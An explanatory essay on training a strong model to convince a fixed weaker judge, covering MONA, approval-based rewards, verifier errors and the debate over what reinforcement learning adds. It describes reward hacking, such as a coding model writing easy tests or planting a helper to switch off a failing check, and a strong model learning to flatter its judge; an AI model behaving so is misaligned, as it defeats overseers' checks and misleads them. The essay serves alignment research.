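# Training a strong model only to convince a fixed weaker judge, and whether the gains of reinforcement learning survive

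## What is the proposal, and what is the objection to it?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The source of the reward therefore has a large effect on what the finished model does.

A developer can keep a weaker model fixed and reward a stronger one only when its proposals convince the weaker one. The hope is that the stronger model then gains nothing from reasons the weaker model cannot follow. The objection is that this also gives up most of what makes reinforcement learning powerful. Both the proposal and the objection come from a short exchange of comments on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, and neither side fully worked out its case there.

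### The terms, in one example

Suppose a strong coding model proposes a change to a company's program. The proposal contains the edited lines and a few sentences explaining what they are for. A weaker model reads the proposal and accepts or rejects it.

The strong model's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in each situation. Here, the situation is the current code plus, for example, a bug report, and the outputs are the changes the model might write. Training makes the changes that earn reward more likely. The weaker model is the *judge*, and it is a *fixed judge* if its weights don't change while the strong model trains. The *acting model* is the one whose choice takes effect in the program.

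The company could reward the strong model in two ways. Under *outcome reward*, it would install the change, run the program, and base the reward on whether the bug has gone and whether anything else has broken by next week. Under *approval*, the judge would read the change and score how good it looks before anyone runs it, and that score would stand whatever happened afterwards. The ground truth is whether the change was in fact a good one. The judge's score can differ from it, since a change can look fine and fail or look strange and work, and so can the result of a week of passing tests.

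### MONA: approval at every step

Outcome reward has a well-known weakness called reward hacking, in which the model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, January 2025) divides the problem in two. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. In multi-step reward hacking, the model follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are needed together to earn the high total reward. For example, a coding model might first write very easy tests and then write poor code that passes them.

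Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits each action with everything that follows from it. At step *i* the training favours whatever action makes this sum largest, on average:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If an odd edit today makes a high score possible next week, that later score makes the model more likely to repeat the edit, even if nobody understands the connection.

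MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts the sum off after the first step and adds a new term:

(immediate reward at step i) + (approval at step i)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The action gets no credit for later rewards. The trained model can still carry out long plans, but the foresight in them has to come from the overseer. In *MONA*, the forum post that presents the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-reward". They contrast it with "foresight-via-optimization", which they say is normally the source of most of reinforcement learning's power.

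For this to work, the approval must not depend on the action's actual outcome. The overseer may think for a long time, ask the model to explain itself, consult another language model, or spend thousands of hours researching a forecast. But the overseer may not carry out the action and score it by its result, because that would indirectly bring back the later reward.

The post compares the strategies that people know how to evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight at night. Scalable oversight, a family of methods that give human or AI evaluators extra help, tries to widen the beam. MONA keeps the beam the same width and removes the model's incentive to leave it. In the paper's small experiments, MONA prevented multi-step hacks that ordinary training produced.

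MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, as the MONA paper acknowledges. The model still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a rater believe that a step will turn out well. The paper also accepts that a model trained with MONA would find some brilliant moves hard or impossible to learn, such as move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. That move baffled top players, and an overseer would not have seen the point of it beforehand.

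### The comment

Lee made the proposal in a comment under the forum post, collected in *All of Knight Lee's Comments + Replies*, as a possible generalisation of MONA. A weaker model that people have some grounds to trust makes the decisions, and a stronger model that they do not trust gives it ideas and advice. Training rewards the stronger model based only on whether the weaker model likes the advice, regardless of how well the weaker model then does with it.

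In the coding example, the strong model writes a change and argues for it, the weaker model decides what goes into the program, and the strong model gets its reward when the weaker model accepts the change. If J(s, a) is the judge's score for advice a in situation s, the strong model's only training objective is to maximize the average of J(s, a).

According to Lee, the safety motive is that the stronger model cannot benefit from reasons for its advice that the weaker model cannot see or understand, so training never teaches the stronger model to have such reasons.

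Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strong model could propose a plain repair, which the judge scores at 0.8 and which would earn 5 points of outcome reward over the following month. It could also propose a change containing a peculiar helper function that will let it switch off a failing check later. The judge cannot tell what the function is for and scores this change at 0.6, but it would earn 9 points. Outcome reward trains the model towards the change with the helper function, while a fixed judge trains it towards the plain repair. The judge can do this without detecting the trick, as long as it gives a lower score to code it cannot make sense of.

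The third change is an unusual reorganisation of the code that really would make the program much better, and it would also earn 9 points. The judge finds it just as peculiar as the second change and gives it the same 0.6, so the model learns to avoid it. Training only on the judge's score therefore protects against hidden tricks but also discards improvements the judge can't recognise, as in the case of move 37.

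All of this assumes that the judge marks down what it does not understand, or at least does not mark it up. In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, defended a version of that assumption. He said that the preparatory steps of a reward hack usually look weird for the task, and that an overseer will score them lower for that reason alone. Filan objected that if an honest step and a preparatory one got equal scores, the outcome would depend on which the model happened to try first. Lindner replied that he expects the honest step to score somewhat higher, even with a noisy judge. That expectation is reasonable for a judge that nobody is trying to persuade, but less clearly so once a stronger model has spent a whole training run learning what persuades that particular judge.

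### The reply

Another commenter replied that it all depends on whether the weaker model is also being trained. Lee's comment had allowed for this, proposing that the weaker model learn over time which ideas work better, through some process safer than the one used on the strong model.

The commenter first considered the case where developers do train the weaker model to succeed at the task, and argued that it would learn to accept whatever the stronger model advises and stop being a constraint. If the strong coder's changes are usually better than anything the weaker model would have picked, the weaker model gets the most reward by approving them all. The commenter thought this "pretty fatal to the proposal". Lee disputed this in the thread, then edited the original comment to express doubt about training the weaker model by reinforcement learning on long-run results.

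In another version of the proposal, the weaker model stays fixed and only the stronger one trains, on whether it convinces the weaker one. The commenter's objection to this version was about capability, that it probably doesn't get the benefits of reinforcement learning. As the commenter described it, reinforcement learning gets a model to produce actions that an evaluator rates as good, and this can make the model more capable because evaluating an action is often easier than generating one, or takes fewer resources. The commenter put much less weight on this objection, calling it "just a heuristic" and saying that more thought might show the approach to be reasonable.

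The reply also raised the alignment tax, the performance a developer gives up for safety. Under Lee's arrangement only the smaller model can act in the world, whereas a developer can apply MONA to the most capable model available. Lee answered that the tax should be about the same, since a weaker model sets the stronger one's reward in both schemes, and the weaker model can carry out the advice unaltered. That seems right when the judge accepts or refuses complete changes to a program, but it is less obvious when the judge needs skill to apply the advice.

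### Four arrangements side by side

In the interview with Filan, Lindner places MONA on a spectrum from imitation, where the model copies what a person would have done, to full optimisation for outcomes. The table adds Lee's arrangement with the judge held fixed, and in it the weaker model is both the one to be copied and the one that approves.

| Arrangement | Which model acts | Whose weights change | What training rewards |
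|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Strong model | Strong model | Closeness to the change the weaker model would have written |
| Outcome reward | Strong model | Strong model | What happens after the change goes in, including at later steps |
| Approval (MONA) | Strong model | Strong model | How good each step looks to the overseer, regardless of later results |
| Convincing a fixed judge | Weaker model, on the strong model's advice | Strong model | Whether the weaker model accepts the advice |

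The last two rows differ mainly in who acts, and that difference may be small. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post, a participant described MONA as a loop in which the strong model proposes a step, the weak model scores it, the step goes ahead, and the process repeats from the new situation. On this participant's reading, Lee's version also lets the weak model ask questions and alter the step. But the participant argued that a strong model trained long enough against an unchanging weak one will learn to answer the questions in advance and anticipate the alterations, making the two schemes essentially equivalent. Lee accepted part of this and described pure MONA as the special case in which the evaluator gets no reinforcement learning.

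If that is right, the second branch of the reply, which objects to fixed judges on grounds of capability, seems to count against MONA too. Yet MONA argues that its method can produce models better than the overseer. Lindner's reason is one that the reply assumes is no longer available. He told Filan that he finds it much easier to evaluate a research proposal than to come up with one, and that he often recognises a student's idea as excellent when he would never have had it himself. A model trained on his approval could therefore become a better researcher than he is, which a model that merely copied him could not. This reasoning doesn't require Lindner to keep learning while the model trains.

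It is unclear from the reply whether the fixed judge keeps the advantage or whether having to convince a judge removes it. Lee's later comments in the thread suggest that the answer depends on the task. When a good idea is obvious once proposed, Lee thought a judge with no training of its own might do as well as the best reinforcement learning. When good ideas are hard to evaluate but even harder to find, the strong model may learn to flatter the judge, and the judge might need some training. When evaluating an idea is harder than producing one, the strong model doesn't help under either scheme, and the weaker model is in effect working alone.

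## How can reinforcement learning make a model better than the one that grades it?

Lindner's example of the student's research idea shows that a person can recognise good work they could not have produced. Reinforcement learning can turn a grader's ability to recognise good work into another model's ability to produce it. The grader selects among the model's own attempts, and training makes the kind it selects more common. In tasks with several steps, getting better at the later steps also changes which first steps are worth taking.

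### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

For a single problem, the model writes a group of attempts, say eight, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The grader gives each attempt a reward, for instance 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the experiments below, attempt *i* gets an "advantage" of

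Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125, the success gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. The next time the model is given a similar problem, it samples from its changed policy.

The model produces all the attempts itself, so the grader never has to write a solution, whereas imitation needs someone who can write one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to earlier methods that had parts of the loop. One had a model write explanations and fine-tuned it on the successful ones. Another sampled many solutions to school mathematics problems and used a trained verifier to evaluate them.

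The model has to succeed sometimes. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the rewards provide no learning signal. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They point out that it happens on exactly the problems where the model most needs to learn.

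### How much a judge can filter out

Suppose a model solves a certain problem 5% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ, which is about 92% for 50 attempts. A company with a perfect checker could therefore get a right answer about 92% of the time by running the model 50 times and keeping an answer that passes.

A weaker model acting as judge will make mistakes. Say it accepts a share *t* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Bayes' rule then gives

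odds that an accepted answer is right = original odds × t/f

Here are the results for 1,000 attempts by the same model, of which 50 are right and 950 wrong.

| t | f | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 25 | 9.5 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 95 | 5% |

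In the last row *t* equals *f*, so the judge's verdicts don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The judge in the third row rejects half of all right answers but still does far better than the one in the first row, because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. Neither *t* nor *f* depends directly on how often the judge could solve the problem itself. A judge that would never find the answer can still have a high *t* and a low *f* if checking is easy enough.

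Training builds this filtering into the model's weights. If the model learns to write answers in the proportions that the judge accepted, then with the first judge in the table its first attempt will be right 32% of the time, without generating extra attempts to discard. The judge can then filter the new model's attempts. If *t* and *f* stay the same, a second round raises accuracy to 81% and a third to about 97%.

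That calculation overrates the judge because it assumes that the judge's errors are random, so a wrong answer accepted once will probably be rejected the next time. If the judge instead accepts the same tenth of wrong answers every time, perhaps the ones with a confident tone, all 95 of them pass the second round and the share of right answers stays at 32%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, makes the same distinction, noting that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones.

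GRPO compares each reward with an average, so the difference *t* − *f* matters, not the ratio. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training stalls or makes the model worse when this difference is zero or negative. When it is positive, random noise mostly slows training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with real test suites that were too lenient but still had a positive *t* − *f*, and wrong answers did not become more common. The rule does not hold for systematic errors, which could delay learning, halt it early or ruin it in the controlled runs of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), and *t* − *f* was a poor guide to which would happen. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which a fixed verifier's reward rises while correctness falls.

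### Valuing actions afresh

Filtering treats each output as complete. In a task with many steps, the value of a step also depends on what the model will do next, which creates a second source of improvement.

The textbook form of this is policy iteration, which alternates between evaluation and improvement. Evaluation calculates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and following the current policy π from then on. Improvement creates a new policy that picks the action with the highest Q in every situation. If the values are exact, the new policy is at least as good as the old one everywhere. But the values are now out of date, because they were calculated with the old policy handling all the later steps. So the procedure evaluates again, and some actions that had low values now have high ones.

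In an example with invented numbers, the coding model can either make a plain repair or reorganise the code. The repair works 50% of the time. The reorganisation always works if the model completes the follow-up edits, but it does so only 20% of the time, so the repair is the better first step. If practice raises that rate to 80%, a fresh evaluation will rate the same reorganisation above the repair. Learning to start reorganisations then brings the model into new situations where it can improve further.

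AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind presented in 2017, used a version of this and learned without any human games. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search uses those suggestions to look ahead and usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the move the search chose and the eventual winner, and the next search starts from the stronger network. No stronger player graded the program's moves, and the only outside judgement came from the rules of Go, which determine the winner.

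Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used AlphaGo as a model for what he called capability amplification. A developer starts with a weak agent and makes it more capable by some slow method, such as having many copies of it work on parts of a problem. The developer then trains a new agent to give the group's answers quickly, and repeats the process with that agent. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe this as building up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. They note that amplification uses no external reward function but otherwise closely resembles Expert Iteration, which also trains a fast policy on the results of a slower search.

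Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected that this exception spoils the analogy with Go. He argued that AlphaGo stays aimed at winning because its search ends in an exact formal measure. He asked readers to imagine instead a network whose Go moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 rounds of computation, runs it for 200 more, and so on, with nothing outside the system to indicate whether the play is still improving. Yudkowsky argued that this process can get no further than the opinion the original network would eventually settle on, so amplification works only if the original network would become very smart given unlimited time.

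Christiano largely accepted this limit, agreeing that amplification does no better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects humans to eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face. A weaker model that scores proposals without ever seeing results is closer to Yudkowsky's network than to the rules of Go. If that model is also fixed, the score it gives a proposed reorganisation won't rise just because the strong model has become better at completing one.

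### Does training add abilities, or make existing ones more frequent?

If reinforcement learning works by filtering a model's own attempts, it seems unable to teach the model anything it never does. Researchers have debated since 2025 how strict this limit is. The debate is about what the model could do before training, not about the grader's ability. In most of these experiments, the grader is an answer key or a set of program tests, which can't solve problems, and the researchers all agree that training against it makes models right more often.

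Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right, for models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but their base models caught up and then overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 steadily fell.

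Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves given many attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training pushing success rates towards the extremes. If a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, it scores 10% at pass@1 and almost 100% at pass@100. If training then raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to 0.01% on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@100 falls to about 50%.

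Yue and colleagues also found that the problems the trained model solved on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 were nearly a subset of those the base model solved. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that test covered only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger teacher beat its base model at every *k*. So a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a teacher that has them, but a weaker judge can't serve as that teacher.

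Later work mostly confirms this picture for single-answer mathematics and science problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), the broadest check, compares 20 released models with the models they started from. It splits each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the word budget, being right more often once finished, and "reach", which is solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, minus the reverse. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the solutions. All the starting models were already strong reasoners, which may have left less to discover. Eight tries are also too few to show that a problem was out of reach, but that should make reach look larger, so the small figure is fairly good evidence that training added little reach.

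Two smaller results are consistent with this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterward. Before this training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 samples. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633.

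#### Right answers from bad reasoning

One reply is that pass@k overstates the base model's ability, because a model given hundreds of tries at a problem with a numerical answer will sometimes reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. Another language model checked the reasoning. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outscored its base model at every *k* up to 1,024.

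They also prove a result similar to the rule about *t* and *f*. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. If α is larger than β, GRPO on average makes correct reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer. The size of this effect is proportional to α − β.

The reply explains part of Yue and colleagues' result but probably not all of it. They had anticipated the problem and checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that the base model could solve. On 24 of 25 such school mathematics problems, the model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning. Guesswork can't easily explain their coding results either, since a program has to pass every test.

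#### Old skills in new combinations

Another argument is that even if training only sharpens what a model can already do, this is enough to produce new abilities. Wang and colleagues consider a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). They tested this by training models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then giving them problems with two to five operations. Success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

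Wang and colleagues describe the model with a 0.24% success rate as incapable of the task because they expect it to fail all 128 attempts. By their own formula, though, it would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. Yue and colleagues, who sampled that many times on some benchmarks, would probably have counted the problem as within the base model's reach. So some of the disagreement is over how rare success must be before a model counts as incapable. Either way, going from 0.24% to 17% is a large change for someone using the model.

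Other experiments on combining skills have mixed results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target number. Training carried over to larger puzzles and to solution structures the model had not seen in training. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each and did not reliably combine them. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but training on single skills may not be enough for the combined task.

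In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a small model knew before reinforcement learning. They used two types of arithmetic problem, one easiest to work forwards and the other backwards. Some models were taught only the forward method, some only the backward method and some a random mixture, and all three groups began at about 80% accuracy. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, the forward-only models plateaued at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%, and none of them discovered the method they hadn't been taught. The mixed models passed 95%, mainly because they had learned which method suits which problem.

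#### Problems the model never solves

The hardest case for reinforcement learning is a problem with no successes to reinforce. To create one, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, turned an old computer game about designing robot factories into a programming language that no model could have seen. They then chose a family of puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model never solved in 128 attempts. Training with a plain pass-or-fail reward did not improve the model, as expected from the zero-advantage argument.

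They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model began to improve but soon levelled off, with almost no complete solutions. When they switched that model back to pass-or-fail grading, it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then suddenly improved until it solved essentially all of them. This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning isn't strictly limited to solutions the base model can already sample. However, the method needed a grader that could detect when a program was partly correct, which most judges of finished answers don't do.

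Cai and colleagues overcame the same obstacle with outside help. In each round, they found problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, gave the model worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five starting models, pass@256 ended up 9.8 points above the base on average, while reinforcement learning alone left it 0.5 points below. The new methods came from a teacher, so the result shows how far a little imitation can extend the set of methods that reinforcement learning can draw on.

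#### Where the two sides may both be right

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to settle the question by controlling everything a model was trained on. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but did not change pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model rarely solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems longer than any in its original training. Reinforcement learning on problems well beyond the model's range did not produce such gains.

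Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, likewise argues that the question can't be answered without knowing what the base model can already do, including whether it ever samples a full solution and whether it can carry out each part separately. In Qu's experiments with three small models, models that had mastered the parts did not always learn to combine them through reinforcement learning.

Tasks with several rounds of action may behave differently. Yue and colleagues had suggested that reinforcement learning might need this kind of interaction to go beyond the base model. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, with three training algorithms and on tasks that included a grid-crossing game and multi-turn coding. This result is consistent with improvements in later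 steps changing the value of earlier ones, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

The most valuable problems for training thus seem to be those where success is rare but possible, and an imperfect judge does worst on these same problems. If a model is right once in a thousand attempts, a judge with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 accepts about 110 wrong answers for every right one. For even half the accepted answers to be right, the judge would have to accept fewer than one in a thousand wrong answers. An answer key or a proof checker can do that. A weaker model reading an argument might do it too, but only where spotting a wrong answer is much easier than finding a right one.

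## When is judging an answer easier than producing it?

People who say that evaluation is easier than generation can mean three things. One is that judging an answer takes less time or computation than finding it. Another is that judging is more accurate, so a model can improve its own answers by checking them, even if checking takes as long as answering. The third is that judging needs less skill, so a judge who could never have found the answer can still tell whether it is right.

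A person can check an ordinary sudoku for repeated digits in a minute and catch nearly every mistake, even if they couldn't solve the puzzle. But judging can have one of these advantages without the others. A programmer who spends one afternoon writing code and another rereading it will usually find some of her mistakes. This makes the code more accurate, but it saves no time and takes the same skill. A clerk who knows only the rules of inference can check a fully written-out formal proof line by line. This takes less skill than finding the proof, but it might take him months even if the mathematician found the argument in a week. Judging can also be quick but still require skill. Checking a very small sudoku takes few steps, yet most language models can't do it well enough to improve their own solutions.

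Training against a fixed weaker judge works only if the claim about skill is true, because the strong model will propose answers that the judge could not have written. It doesn't help if either model is good at checking its own work. Most published measurements compare a model with itself, so they mainly test the claim about accuracy.

### How much a model gains by checking itself

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the usual definition of the generation-verification gap. One model answers a question many times, a judge scores the answers, and the low-scoring answers drop out. Then

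gap = accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the answers

The first judge in the earlier table raises the share of right answers from 5% to 32%, a gap of 27 points. The gap is positive whenever a judge's scores correlate positively with correctness on the answers of the particular model it is judging.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models of several sizes and usually had each model judge its own answers. On two sets of math problems, the medium and large models always gained from filtering when they reasoned in writing before giving a score. With nearly every method, the smallest models gained nothing, although they could solve some of the problems. Two other tasks gave more surprising results, shown here for three Qwen-2 models.

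| Model size (parameters) | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Models of every size showed almost no gap on the trivia questions. A model has to know a fact to recognise the right answer, and if it knows the fact, it can answer the question itself. The sudokus were 4-by-4 grids, and large sudokus are a standard example of a problem that is far harder to solve than to check. Yet only the largest models gained on them, with the 72-billion-parameter model rising from about 9% to 26%. After seeing these results, Song and colleagues suggested that the smaller models may have seen plenty of mathematics checking in pre-training but little sudoku checking. If they are right, the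 amount of computation a check takes does little to predict which models can carry it out.

The gains also ended quickly. When models trained repeatedly on their own filtered answers, the gap on school mathematics fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at every model size. The share of problems solved at least once in many attempts fell too, possibly because the models had settled on wrong answers to some questions. The steady gains in the earlier calculation depended on random errors, but a model's errors in judging its own work are evidently far from random.

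### Weaker judges of stronger models

Song and colleagues also had models from two families judge one another's answers. With the model that wrote the answers held fixed, the gap grew with the size of the judge. It shrank when the same judge assessed a larger model, whose mistakes were harder to see. A small model judging a large one was not guaranteed to produce any gain.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined this more closely with 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model solved about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and judged answers to them. The paper measured how often each judge accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, which gives *t* and *f* from the previous section.

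Harder problems made judges reject more right answers but had no consistent effect on how many wrong ones they accepted. This is fairly encouraging for a weak judge, which can filter well even if it rejects many right answers. But as the model writing the answers got stronger, judges caught far fewer of its mistakes and accepted only slightly more of its right answers. If the same holds for a single model as it improves, a fixed judge will get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones over a training run, even if the strong model learns nothing about persuasion. The experiment didn't test this, because it used only ready-made models, none of which had trained against its judge.

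On easy problems, models that were better at solving were hardly better at judging. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving ability, and on hard ones it improved only above a threshold. In some cases, particularly when a strong model wrote the answers, replacing GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter judge made little difference, but only because neither judge helped much. So a weak judge can be about as good as a strong one for two different reasons, and this is encouraging only on the easier problems.

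Summarising text gives the best evidence that a small judge can be enough. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model on pairs of summaries, each marked with the one people preferred. A developer can train the model on the pairs directly, or use them to train a reward model, which scores summaries, and then train the main model on its own summaries using those scores. The second method adds no information about what people like, and in theory the two should give the same result if the main model and the reward model can represent the same range of preferences. But in the paper's experiments, the second method won by about 10 to 12 percentage points in comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

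Their explanation is that a rule for recognising good summaries is simpler than a rule for writing them, so a model can learn the first from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among the ways of writing that satisfy some simple rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the summarising model picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model of the same size as the summarising model, and a much larger one did no better.

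They then tried to eliminate the advantage. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, so writing one was hardly more complicated than scoring one, and the second method's lead shrank to about 1 point. In another, the second method had no lead. That test used ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many of a summary's words appear in the same order in a reference summary written by a person. A judge can't compute that score without the reference summary, and a judge that has the reference could just output it as its own summary.

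These results fit the claim about skill better than the results on self-checking do, because the small reward model was useful for training a larger writer. But the reward model had first been trained for this one task on a large set of human preferences, and a general-purpose weaker model asked whether a proposal is convincing has had no such training. Summaries are also short, and a slightly worse one does little harm.

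### The argument over alignment research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has no answer key. Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of this research while people evaluate the results, and they have argued at length about whether evaluating it would be easier than doing it.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields and very probably in alignment research. He points to peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. By his estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

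That is good evidence that judging research takes less work than doing it. It is weaker evidence that the judgments are accurate, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees with the same blind spots would agree on papers they had both misjudged. It is almost no evidence that judging takes less skill, since the reviewers do the same kind of research as the authors.

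Leike's examples from sport and shopping are closer to the position of a weak judge. Football fans can see which team is winning without being able to play like professionals, and people who could never build a phone can compare two of them. But fans can check a scoreboard and buyers can use a phone for a week, while a judge who scores proposals in advance has no results to look at. In Leike's example of a market without such feedback, buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what is in the pills or whether they work, and sellers flood the market with poor products.

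He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, humans would be in trouble even without AI, because a person who solved the problem could never convince anyone else. One participant in a LessWrong discussion replied that readers rely partly on a human author's good faith, trusting that any mistakes are at least honest. Another expected people to accept alignment proposals too readily, because informal arguments with hidden flaws often persuade them.

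John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who took part in that discussion, made the objection with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look like good alignment proposals to a given reader. Exponentially fewer would also be good, because they have to meet an additional, complicated condition. Another participant illustrated this by supposing that 2²⁰⁰ documents look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A system that picks a promising-looking document at random then has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking a correct one, and selecting harder for documents that look promising doesn't improve the odds.

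Paul Christiano replied that the same counting argument would apply equally to human researchers, who also write documents that have to look good to readers. He thought the argument must be wrong because its conclusion doesn't depend on how good the reader is, unless the reader is almost perfect. He thought fooling a judge may be easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but becomes harder as the evaluation gets longer and well-informed critics join in. Wentworth answered that human researchers can inspect the thinking behind their own proposals, so they don't have to judge them by the finished text alone. But he agreed that the crux of their disagreement was whether the reader's ability matters.

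In the earlier formula, Wentworth takes the original odds that a proposal is right to be astronomically small, so no realistic judge could filter out enough wrong proposals. Christiano seems right that a count of documents can't supply those odds, because they depend on how the proposal's author writes, and a model that has learned from human research doesn't pick documents at random. But the count is a better guide to the direction in which training pushes the model. If the reward depends only on looking good, the reward itself doesn't favour the small fraction of good-looking proposals that are correct.

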